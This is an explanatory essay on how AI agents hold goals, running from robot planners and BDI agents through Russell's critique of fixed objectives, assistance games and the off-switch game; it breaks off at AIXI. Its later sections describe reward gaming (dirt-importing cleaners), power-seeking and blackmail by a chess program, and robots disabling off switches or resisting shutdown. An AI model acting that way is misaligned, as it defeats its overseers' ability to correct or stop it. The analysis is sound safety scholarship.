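| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
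| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The planner took 16 seconds per action. A rival planner that used a video-generating model took four minutes and never completed a pick-and-place task. But the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. For pick-and-place, they also supplied two intermediate images, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and switched between the goals on a fixed schedule. By choosing the intermediate goals and their timing, the team in effect did the long-range planning that STRIPS did automatically.

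A goal image is also less flexible than a reward function. It specifies everything in view, including the position of the arm, so a user cannot easily ask for the cup to be on the plate and leave the rest open. The planner scores only the predicted end of a sequence. It does not maximise expected utility, because the predictor gives a single outcome with no probabilities. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) mentions a version that predicts a range of outcomes, but its developers have tested it only on toy problems.

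Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled up the approach with predictors of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on data from 12 kinds of robot. They call the model "goal-agnostic". Given a single image of the final state and no intermediate goals, the largest model controlled a real arm and succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it. A competing network that followed written instructions succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53%. Zholus and colleagues caution that the two are not directly comparable. They suggest that the competitor failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its training data, a problem that does not arise for a planner given its goal as an image.

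Better models of the world may still leave much room for improvement. In a simulated kitchen, none of the RoboJEPA models could push an object towards its target until training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which bases its predictions on separate objects, reports 86.1% success on a set of robot-arm tasks with visual goals, against 35.2% for a later version of V-JEPA 2.

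All of these tests swap one tabletop task for another, and the training data limits how much the tasks can vary. V-JEPA 2 learned from recordings of people using robot arms to carry out tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them down. Assran and colleagues had to limit each planned movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in the training data. Their predictor never received a goal, but it learned what an arm can do from movements that operators chose for their own goals.

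## Agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions

V-JEPA 2's planner took 16 seconds to choose each movement and then started again from a new camera image. A cup on a table stays put for that long, but the situation at an airport can change before the calculation ends. Researchers who wanted agents for such places gave them intentions, a record of what the agent has already decided to do, in addition to beliefs and goals.

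### Why a limited reasoner makes plans

The idea came from the philosopher Michael Bratman. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans, with a role of their own in reasoning. Philosophers had often explained intentions in terms of beliefs and desires, so that someone who raises an arm to hail a cab simply wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will get one. Bratman's article *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) summarises his argument. People settle some things in advance, rather than deciding everything when the time comes, because deliberation takes time and because they have to coordinate their own activities with each other and with other people's.

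Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it leaves open how he will get to the airport. He has also arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can dismiss the afternoon limousine without weighing its merits. That leaves a cab and a bus, which he compares on speed, convenience and cost. He chooses between them based on his beliefs and desires, but his earlier intentions determined which options he had to compare.

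This saves effort only if intentions are fairly stable. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and on the way there she learns of a string quartet she could hear instead. She might prefer the quartet if she compared the options again, but reconsidering takes time, and she may have fitted other plans around the theatre. Bratman argues that it can be reasonable for her to carry on even if she would have changed her mind had she stopped to think, because the gain from switching may not make up for the time and disruption of reconsidering. She can't weigh this up every time either, so she relies on habits about when to reconsider, which Bratman judges by their expected long-term effect on the satisfaction of her rational desires. An ideal expected-utility maximiser, which deliberates instantly and without effort, would not need such habits.

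Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned the argument into an outline for a machine in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). The machine stores beliefs, desires and intentions, and a library of plans that serve as recipes. A *compatibility filter* removes new options that conflict with existing plans, and a *filter override* specifies when a conflicting option deserves attention anyway. If the delivery robot is taking coffee to the office, the filter might remove a request to fetch a parcel from the mail room, while a fire alarm would trigger the override. The plans no longer limit the robot's deliberation if the override is too sensitive, and the robot ignores important changes if it is not sensitive enough.

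### Belief boxes and desire boxes

Philosophers of mind use a related image, in which a person has a "belief box" and a "desire box". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* traces the term to Stephen Schiffer (1981) and explains how it was used by Jerry Fodor, who argued that people think in an inner language. On Fodor's theory, someone believes that there is juice in the refrigerator if a sentence with that meaning is in her belief box, and wants there to be juice in the refrigerator if the sentence is in her desire box. Fodor also wrote of an intention box.

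The boxes are a metaphor. In *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, Adam Pautz explains that a sentence is "in" a box if it plays a certain role in the person's mental life, and that the theory does not require a single store. Pautz draws one sufficient condition from Fodor and Ernest Lepore that comes close to decision theory. On this condition, inner sentences count as beliefs and desires if they work together to cause actions that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. Fodor's theory could therefore be true even if the brain has no separate compartment for desires.

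Fodor claimed that beliefs and desires are explicit when they cause behaviour. Nobody needs an inner sentence that there are no elephants on Jupiter until the question comes up. According to the encyclopedia, Fodor's theory also does not require Dennett's chess program, an apparent counterexample that moves its queen early, to contain a rule about the queen, because the program never consults one.

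Pautz raises a different difficulty by imagining an early human, without language, who gets cheese for pressing a button when two coloured chips differ. The chips are red and green, and she presses. On Fodor's theory, her belief box contains "the colours differ" and "pressing when they differ brings cheese". A momentary malfunction then replaces these with "the colours are the same" and "pressing when they are the same brings cheese". The two errors cancel out, so she still presses, and by stipulation her experiences and all her dispositions to act stay the same. On Pautz's reading, the theory implies that she now believes red and green look alike. Pautz finds this absurd and concludes that beliefs and desires depend on a person's experiences and dispositions rather than on which sentences are stored inside.

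### Air traffic and the third store

Engineers who build agents from beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI agents) can give the program an actual store for each. In 1995, *BDI Agents*, by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, brought together the logic they had published in 1991 and the systems they had built, including OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. OASIS ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as modelling the wind and working out the landing order.

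Rao and Georgeff derive the three stores from what the system has to do. It receives wind readings from only some aircraft at some times, and no single reading describes the whole wind field, so it has to store information and update it. They call this store "beliefs", and it could be a database or a single variable. The system also needs its objectives and their priorities, which they call desires. They point out that a program could compute these whenever it needs them, so they do not show here that the system must store a goal.

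Storing intentions can save a system from replanning every time its circumstances change. Suppose that working out a landing order takes 10 seconds and the wind changes every 12 seconds. A system that starts again after every change, as decision theory recommends, spends 10 of every 12 seconds calculating. If the wind changes every 8 seconds, it never finishes. Ordinary software has the opposite fault, because once started it runs to the end, even if a runway has closed in the meantime. Rao and Georgeff propose storing the chosen course of action and reconsidering it only after significant changes. This assumes that the system can recognise a significant change almost instantly, since a check that took as long as the planning would save no time.

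### From a decision tree to three sets of worlds

Rao and Georgeff also show how their stores relate to a decision tree, the standard diagram of a choice under uncertainty. Suppose an aircraft has to land at 19:00 and can fly a direct path or a longer one. The probability of a headwind is 0.7 and the probability of calm air is 0.3. The direct path gets it there on time in a headwind but four minutes early in calm air, while the longer path gets it there four minutes late in a headwind and on time in calm air.

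The procedure removes each chance node from the tree and makes a copy of the tree for each possible outcome at that node. Each copy is a *possible world* containing only the agent's own choices. The probabilities of the worlds represent beliefs, and the payoffs on the paths represent desires. A rule such as maximising expected utility then selects a path, and a third set of worlds containing only that path represents the intention.

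| World | Probability (belief) | Payoff of direct path (desire) | Payoff of longer path (desire) | Path kept (intention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwind | 0.7 | 10 | 2 | Direct |
| Calm air | 0.3 | 4 | 10 | Direct |

With these payoffs, the direct path has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and the longer path has 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. In this example, beliefs can be separated from desires just as transition probabilities can be separated from reward in a Markov decision process.

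Their logic then replaces the numbers with yes-or-no attitudes, for cases where nobody has good estimates. The agent now treats both winds as possible and desires any path that lands at 19:00, which is the direct path in one world and the longer path in the other. Without the 0.7 that decided between the paths, the agent needs more information or some other rule for choosing.

The logic also links an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Under one optional rule, *strong realism*, an agent desires only what it believes to be an option. Under a looser rule, *weak realism*, it must not desire something if it believes the opposite is inevitable. Changing a belief can then force a change of desire, so beliefs and desires are not fully separable. Rao and Georgeff distinguish twelve such systems and leave the choice to the designer.

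### The interpreter loop

A program that ran on this logic directly could take unlimited time to prove its next step. Rao and Georgeff instead describe a loop that updates the three stores and a queue of events:

1. The option generator reads the events and lists possible responses.
2. The deliberator selects some of them.
3. The program adds the selected options to the intentions.
4. If an intention calls for an action now, the program carries it out.
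5. The program adds new outside events to the queue.
6. It deletes desires and intentions that it has fulfilled.
7. It deletes those that have become impossible.

The working version speeds up the loop by using ready-made plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition, and a body of actions and subgoals. A report of a stronger headwind, for example, could trigger a plan for changing speed. The program doesn't have to search for new plans as STRIPS did, but it can respond only in ways someone has written. In a separate air-combat simulation, replacing Fortran rules with such plans cut the time to change a tactic from two months to less than a day.

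Rao and Georgeff say that a system described in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not contain a separate data structure for each. They chose to include these structures because people can then communicate with the system and maintain it more easily.

### How firmly to hold an intention

Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of agent by what can make them give up an intention. A *blindly committed* agent rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A *single-minded* agent accepts new beliefs and drops an intention if it comes to believe that the intention can't succeed. An *open-minded* agent can also drop an intention because its desires have changed.

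Suppose the delivery robot intends to bring coffee to the office, and its desire to do so reflects the worker's current order.

| Agent | The office is locked for the day | The worker no longer wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Blindly committed | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | Gives up | Keeps trying |
| Open-minded | Gives up | Gives up |

The blindly committed robot keeps trying to enter the locked office because it rejects the belief that the office is locked. Its intention affects its beliefs, whereas the robot that estimated which room it was in would have reached the same estimate whatever its reward.

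The sequencing agent in OASIS was single-minded. Once it had chosen a landing order, it kept that order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind shifted but every aircraft could still arrive on time, the agent did not recalculate, even if a better order had become available.

Cohen and Levesque (1990) had also analysed an agent's commitment earlier, in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, by specifying when it can drop its goals. Rao and Georgeff treat commitment as a setting for the user to adjust to the application, and do not claim that any one strategy is correct.

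### Testing commitment in Tileworld

The best strategy might depend on how quickly the world changes, and researchers could vary that rate in a simulation. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a grid on which a simulated robot delivers tiles to holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version to compare levels of commitment. According to *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a later paper by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, they measured how efficiently the robot collected points as the world changed at different speeds. A "cautious" robot replanned at every change, and a "bold" one kept its plan and reconsidered only at crucial moments. Georgeff adds that a robot that never reconsidered did better than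 the cautious one when the world changed slowly, but quickly became worse as changes sped up. He concludes that an agent should commit to its plans and reconsider them at crucial moments.

Martha Pollack's replication used a richer Tileworld, in which the robot also had to maintain its fuel supply and could stockpile tiles. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack reports that the team tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 speeds of environmental change, running 51 trials of each combination, or 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where one tick is the time the robot takes to move one unit of distance. The least committed robot interrupted its actions to assess every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

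More committed robots tended to score higher. The table compares the most and least committed robots at five of the speeds. The *t* statistic measures the gap between their average scores relative to the variation between trials.

| Speed of change | *t* | Probability of such a result if commitment made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | Below 0.15 |
| 5 | 3.15 | Below 0.0025 |
| 20 | 7.00 | Below 0.0005 |
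| 40 | 3.16 | Below 0.0005 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | Below 0.25 |

Pollack describes the difference as "not enormous", but it was statistically significant at every speed except the slowest and the fastest. In a slow world, a robot meets few distractions and has time to consider them. As the world changes faster, time spent thinking does more harm, but so does missing a good opportunity, and in the fastest world both robots failed at most tasks. Beyond a certain point, more commitment did not improve the results.

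These results are consistent with Georgeff's remark about robots that never reconsider, since even Pollack's most committed robot sometimes reconsidered. They support commitment as a way to save computation in a simple simulated world. The experimenters set the scoring rule, so the trials did not test whether an agent should keep its ultimate goals.

### Many desires, some of them in conflict

A BDI agent differs from a machine with one unchanging goal partly because it can have many desires at once, some of them incompatible. Rao and Georgeff use this feature to distinguish desires from the goals of earlier planning programs. Their air-traffic system, for example, might have to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and maximize runway use, when it can't do all three. Their formal logic, however, requires an agent's desires to be consistent, so it fits their informal account only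 loosely.

The desires of a running BDI agent also change. The loop deletes those that are fulfilled or impossible, and an open-minded agent gives up an intention when it no longer has the desire behind it. Rao and Georgeff say that an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires, so they apply commitment only to intentions. An intention is therefore the most stable of an agent's aims only in that it resists reconsideration for a while, as the intention to fly home did in Bratman's example. It ends when the agent has carried it out.

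The program contains no single fixed reward, although one could describe its behavior with one by including the current desires in the state, as with the delivery robot that took changing orders. Some parts of the program are closer to the classical picture of an agent with a fixed goal. The sequencing agent's main objective, for example, was always to land all aircraft safely and in the best order, as measured by a cost function.

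The aims of OASIS were also stored in more than one place. An aircraft agent's desire was to reach the airport at its assigned time, which the sequencing agent calculated. Saving fuel was another aim, but it was built into the agent's plans, which included only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. Without that restriction, the agent could have met its time by flying low at full speed. A user could change the arrival time by changing one entry, but replacing fuel economy with some other priority would mean rewriting the plans, which Rao and Georgeff classify as a kind of belief.

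### Acting without a central model or goal

Other researchers at the time thought agents in a changing world should store much less. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots from layers of simple behaviours, a design he called the *subsumption architecture*. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors directly to movement. All the layers ran at once, and higher layers could override signals in lower ones. Brooks argued that a robot does better to look at the world again than to maintain an internal model of it.

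Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, presented Pengi in 1987, a program that played a video game in which a penguin moves through a maze of ice blocks while bees hunt it, and either side can kick a block to crush the other. Pengi picked out things by their role at that moment, such as the bee chasing the penguin or the block the penguin was about to kick, and a fixed network of rules turned these into moves. It made no plans and kept no map giving each bee a name and position.

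*Methods for deciding what to do next and learning* describes goals in such systems as implicit, whereas classical planning has explicit ones. Pengi's designers chose its rules so that its moves would kill bees and keep the penguin alive. To make it collect ice blocks instead, they would have had to change the rules, as with the delivery robot that had four rules and no destination.

Georgeff's case for stored beliefs and goals also works as a reply to these designs. An agent with only a local view of the world has to remember what it can no longer sense. It also has to remember its goal to recover when something goes wrong. A traveller who misses a train can find another way because she knows where she is and where she was trying to go. A rule for boarding the train would not help once the train had left. A designer could add a rule for missed trains, but would need further rules for flat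 tyres and closed roads.

Matthew Ginsberg made a related objection in 1989, arguing that a system with a prepared response to every situation would need a table that grows exponentially with the complexity of its surroundings. He gave block stacking as an example of a problem that calls for planning. Chapman replied with a program that stacked the blocks using Pengi's methods and avoided the huge table by looking only at the few blocks that mattered for the next move. His answer depended on the blocks being in plain view, unlike a parcel in another room or a key in a closed drawer.

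Reacting to events and pursuing goals were easier to combine than the dispute between the two approaches suggests. In Rao and Georgeff's system, a sudden event could trigger a plan much as it would trigger a rule, while other plans ran because they served a goal the agent had already adopted. The programmer had to decide in advance which events needed an immediate response and which could wait until the agent had finished what it was doing.

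## The rational-agent textbook and the case against a fixed objective

By the mid-1990s, AI had planners with explicit goals, robots with no explicit goals, and agents that also stored intentions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig covered all of them in one textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, by judging agents on how well they act, regardless of their internal design. More than 1,400 schools have used the book. Russell later concluded that the approach was dangerous for capable machines, and the fourth edition (2020) no longer assumes that an agent's objective is fixed and known to it.

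### A standard set from outside

In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) judge an agent by a *performance measure*, a criterion of success chosen by someone outside the agent. An ideal rational agent takes the action it can expect to score best on this measure, given its built-in knowledge and everything it has perceived. A man who crosses a quiet Paris street to greet a friend is rational even if a door falls off an airliner and kills him. Crossing a busy road without looking is irrational, because looking is one of the available actions and improves the expected result.

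Russell and Norvig want success measured from outside because an agent's opinion of its own success may be worthless. People who fail to get something often decide that they never wanted it. But whoever sets the outside measure can also choose badly. Russell and Norvig warn in a footnote that if a cleaning agent is judged by the amount of dirt it cleans up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly remove it. The designer wants a clean floor, which is harder to measure than a weight of dirt.

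An agent need not contain its performance measure. Russell and Norvig's clock does well if it shows the right time, but no part of it represents that aim, and if its owner flies from California to Australia it keeps showing Californian time. Their example of the square-root key on a calculator is less clear, because the program stops when the square of its answer is close enough to the input, which is nearly the measure itself.

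### Five kinds of agent

The 1995 chapter describes four agent designs, including an automated taxi that runs on condition–action rules and one with an explicit goal. Later editions add a learning agent. The same outside measure (a safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable trip) applies to all of them.

| Type | What it chooses by | What someone must change to send the taxi to a new address |
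|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Rules applied to the current sensor readings | Every rule about turning |
| Model-based reflex | Rules applied to a stored estimate of the situation | Every rule about turning |
| Goal-based | Predictions and a destination | The destination |
| Utility-based | Predictions and a score for each state | The part of the score that concerns the destination |
| Learning | Any of the above, revised in response to feedback | Whatever the design it revises requires |

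The model-based reflex agent has a world model and no goal. A taxi-driving agent that is not looking in the mirror still needs to know whether there is a car in the next lane, so it stores its last sighting and updates it using knowledge of how traffic moves. Its rules then map the updated estimate directly to an action.

A goal-based taxi, like STRIPS, does not rank the plans that reach its goal. A utility-based taxi can trade speed against safety, and can weigh the importance of several aims against the chance of achieving each. Russell and Norvig point out that this takes more computation, whereas a goal-based agent can act as soon as it finds an action that satisfies its goal.

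The learning agent adds a *critic*, which compares the agent's results with a performance standard, and a *learning element*, which uses the critic's feedback to change the rules, the model or the scores. In the textbook, the standard must stay fixed and is conceptually outside the agent, since an agent that could edit the standard might lower it to fit its own behaviour. The designer's objective therefore must not change, but anything the agent uses to choose its actions may change as it learns.

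### The best program for a given machine

No real agent in a complicated environment can always take the action with the highest expected score, because finding that action takes time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, published in the same year as the textbook, Russell and Subramanian looked for a standard that machines could meet. A *calculatively rational* chess program eventually finds the move that was best when it started thinking, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A *metalevel rational* program picks the best computations to carry out before each decision, but picking them also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

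Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs instead of single decisions. An agent has *bounded optimality* if its program is the best one that its machine could run in its environment:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where E is the environment, U is the utility function by which the designer judges results, and V is the value that the program achieves.

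Their main illustration is an automated mail-sorting facility. In a much simpler version, each letter reaches a gate two seconds after a camera photographs it. One program calculates the expected utility of every bin, which takes three seconds and gives the right bin 99% of the time. Another looks up the first digits of the postcode, which takes one second and gives the right bin 90% of the time. A correctly sorted letter scores 1, and a letter that reaches the gate before the decision scores 0. The lookup averages 0.9 and the calculation averages 0. On a machine twice as fast, the calculation takes 1.5 seconds and averages 0.99, so it becomes the better program even though the letters and scoring haven't changed.

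On the slower machine, the winning sorter computes no utilities, and the utility function appears only in the designer's comparison of programs. Russell and Subramanian intended to permit this. They write that what an agent does matters first, and not "even whether it thinks at all", so their definition allows for Brooks's robots and for Agre and Chapman's Pengi. Their theory therefore gives no general reason to expect the best agent for a given machine to contain a utility function.

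### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The problem with the cleaning agent was already familiar in 1960. In an article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned about machines that pursue a badly stated purpose. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of his examples, quoted in the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, is a machine that makes policy by playing war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. Wiener compared such machines to the broom in the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps fetching water until the boy is about to drown.

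Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had learned to beat him, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (abridged in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that, except in rare malfunctions, a machine's output comes only from what people put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

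Samuel's argument answers the fear that machines have wills of their own, but Wiener's war-game machine doesn't need a will to do harm. It follows the programmer's rules exactly, and the ruinous policy is what Samuel called a subsidiary intention. The two men agreed about where the machine's purpose comes from but disagreed about whether that makes the result safe. Samuel's argument would settle the matter only if programmers could foresee what follows from their instructions. Samuel did not change his mind. In his comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, both titled *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised the paper as level-headed, contrasted it with the 1960 article, and wrote of Wiener's later "obsession with the dangers of automation".

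### Russell's criticism of the standard model

Russell gave Wiener's worry a more mathematical form in 2014, in a comment for the website Edge. If a machine optimises a function of many variables but the objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

For example, suppose the delivery robot takes a 28-metre route at up to 2 metres per second. It can also keep up to 1 metre away from people it passes, but each metre of clearance makes the route 10 metres longer. With v for speed and c for clearance, the trip takes

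T = (28 + 10c) / v seconds.

If the robot's only objective is to minimise T, it chooses v = 2 and c = 0, and brushes past everyone to arrive in 14 seconds. With full clearance it would need 19 seconds, and the office worker would gladly wait the extra five. The robot gives up all clearance because clearance takes time and the objective does not include it. If clearance did not affect the time, every amount of it would score equally well, so the claim is only that this happens "often".

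At top speed, leaving a metre of clearance adds 5 seconds to the trip. If the designer includes a term that values the metre at 4 seconds, the robot still leaves no clearance, but if the term values it at 6 seconds, the robot leaves the full metre. The robot moves at top speed in both cases because the objective omits spilt coffee.

Russell developed the criticism in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and it entered the textbook the next year. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig call the practice of giving a machine a fully specified objective to optimise the *standard model*. They find the same practice in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics. It works for chess and for finding the shortest route, where the task comes with its objective. It works less well for a self-driving car, because a car whose only objective was to avoid all risk of injury would never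 drive.

Even a chess program might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power if its sole objective is winning and it can act beyond the board. Russell and Norvig call such behaviour a logical consequence of the objective, and argue that a system with a wrong objective does more harm the more intelligent it is. In a laboratory, researchers can reset the system and correct the objective, but they may not be able to do that with a capable system operating in the world.

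### Uncertainty about what people want

*Human Compatible* proposes three principles. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its main evidence about them is how people behave. The textbook's fourth edition adopts this approach and no longer assumes that the machine knows the objective.

The formal version is an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot receive the same payoff, which is the human's. It depends on a parameter θ that describes her preferences and that only she knows. The robot assigns a probability to each possible θ, updates these probabilities as it watches her, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The robot should learn her preferences without copying them. If it learns that the office worker likes coffee, it should bring her some rather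 than start wanting coffee itself.

Watching people choose may leave the robot unsure. Suppose that the worker wants either coffee or a break, which the robot thinks equally likely. Only the kitchen has coffee, but the kitchen and the courtyard are equally good places for a break. She walks to the kitchen. She was certain to do so if she wanted coffee, and had a one-half chance of doing so if she wanted a break, so the probability that she wants coffee rises to

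0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when every action that is best for a person's true goal is also best for another goal, a robot cannot be certain of the true goal after observing one action, however reliably she chooses. The paper's remedy is for her to choose actions partly to teach the robot, and for the robot to interpret them with that in mind.

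### The off-switch game

Russell's best-known argument for uncertainty concerns a robot that can disable its own off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives the robot three options. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, letting her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the delivery robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of papers on the worker's desk. Throwing them out is worth 10 to her if they are rubbish and −30 if they are notes she needs. Switching off is worth 0. The robot thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the papers are rubbish, so acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the robot waits, and the worker switches it off if the papers are notes and lets it act if they are rubbish, the expected value is 0.8 × 10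 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore gains 6 in expected value by leaving the switch alone.

| Probability that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. The robot gains from waiting only if it treats her decision as information about what she wants. If it regarded the switch as a random event, like lightning, waiting would only average the results of acting and switching off, so it could never beat the better of the two.

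Uncertainty about an objective makes no difference if the agent cannot learn more about it. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent that is unsure which of several reward functions is correct can use their average. If the robot with the papers could not wait, it would do the same and throw them out, for an expected value of 2.

When people make mistakes, the robot has to weigh its own doubts against theirs. For the case where its belief about the value of acting follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

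Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to let the robot act depends on whether the action is good for her, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting for her decision is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and she responds well to how good or bad the action is for her. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what to do and the toddler does not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

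### When the reason to defer runs out

In the bottom row of the table, the robot is certain what the worker wants. It gains nothing by waiting for a worker who never errs, and it doesn't wait for one who sometimes does. At a probability of 0.99, an error rate of 3% is enough to make it act at once, while at 0.8 it would still wait at an error rate of 42%. As the robot learns more about what she wants, it has less reason to defer. Writers on AI safety call this the problem of fully updated deference.

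If the robot's beliefs are correct, bypassing her is harmless and even desirable, since it does so only when it expects to serve her better that way. But its estimate of her reliability may be wrong. In the middle row, if she never errs but the robot believes she errs one time in ten, it will throw out the papers without asking. It may also act without asking when it knows something she does not. Suppose it has seen a colleague copy her notes and cannot tell her. She would rationally press the switch to save the notes, so waiting would be worth nothing to the robot and acting at once would be worth 10. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players who each see only part of the situation.

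Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because an underconfident robot is of little use. In their simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

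The most serious objection concerns errors in the program. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the machine uses 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends and whatever it learns about θ. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1, which adds 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected value. The other cases add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the expected value is negative and the human would do better not to use the machine.

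An off switch doesn't help if a faulty machine decides whether to obey it, because the machine expects to do better by carrying on. Carey compares several ways to fix this problem.

| Design | What the faulty machine does | Best expected value for the human |
|---|---|---|
| It decides for itself whether to shut down | Carries on | Negative |
| Its program forces it to obey a shutdown order | Shuts down | 0.9 |
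| As above, but it can avoid the situations in which the order works | Avoids them | Negative |
| It receives a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a sound machine also does | 0 |
| Shutting down pays as much as it expects from carrying on | Accepts the order if avoiding it costs a little, and avoids it if that gains a little | Positive or negative |

The off-switch theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the machine has the right prior probabilities and the right formula for human payoffs. Carey's machine is uncertain about θ but treats the formula containing θ as certain, so its uncertainty does not protect against an error in the formula. Carey observes that people want a shutdown button precisely for the cases in which other safeguards have failed, and argues for systems whose obedience depends on one small verified component rather than on all their beliefs and values.

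### What the proposal keeps

An assistance-game robot still has beliefs, a model of how the world responds, and a rule for choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their setting as generalising the rational-agent approach. Russell criticises objectives that the machine takes as fully known. His replacement also has a fixed objective, to maximise the human's payoff, and the robot revises only its estimate of what that payoff is.

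The robot's model of the world now includes the person's preferences, just as the state included the office worker's order once a modeller added it. In the usual formulation, these preferences, θ, stay the same throughout the game, so the robot cannot gain by altering what she wants. Real preferences do change, sometimes because of what machines do. A designer who lets θ change has to decide whether the robot should serve her present preferences or her later ones. If it serves the later ones, it may gain by making them easier to satisfy.

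Language models raise a different difficulty, because their designers do not write a component that holds the objective or the uncertainty about it. Engineers train a network to continue text that people wrote, then adjust it using further examples and ratings. Russell has argued that a model trained to imitate people may acquire goals like theirs, such as persuading others or staying alive, and pursue them for itself. That would be a failure in an assistance game, where the machine should help people achieve their goals without adopting them, just as the robot should help a person get coffee without wanting coffee itself.

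A language model that asks before deleting a file behaves like the robot that waits beside the papers. The model may ask because it is unsure what its user wants, or because it learned from examples in which an assistant asks first. A model that asks because it is unsure would probably stop once it became confident, while one that learned to ask from examples might keep asking even when it had no doubt.

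## AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computation

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent that can learn about any environment a computer program could simulate. A robot in an assistance game knows how its environment works and is unsure only about what its user wants. A robot in a Markov decision process is given the probability of every result of every action. AIXI starts without these probabilities, which nobody can write down in most real settings. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), which stands for the agent's weighted mixture of guesses about its environment. Russell and Subramanian looked for the best program that a given machine could run, whereas Hutter assumed unlimited computing power and asked what the best agent would do.

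### The formula from the inside out

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ. Its lifetime is m cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action in one line:

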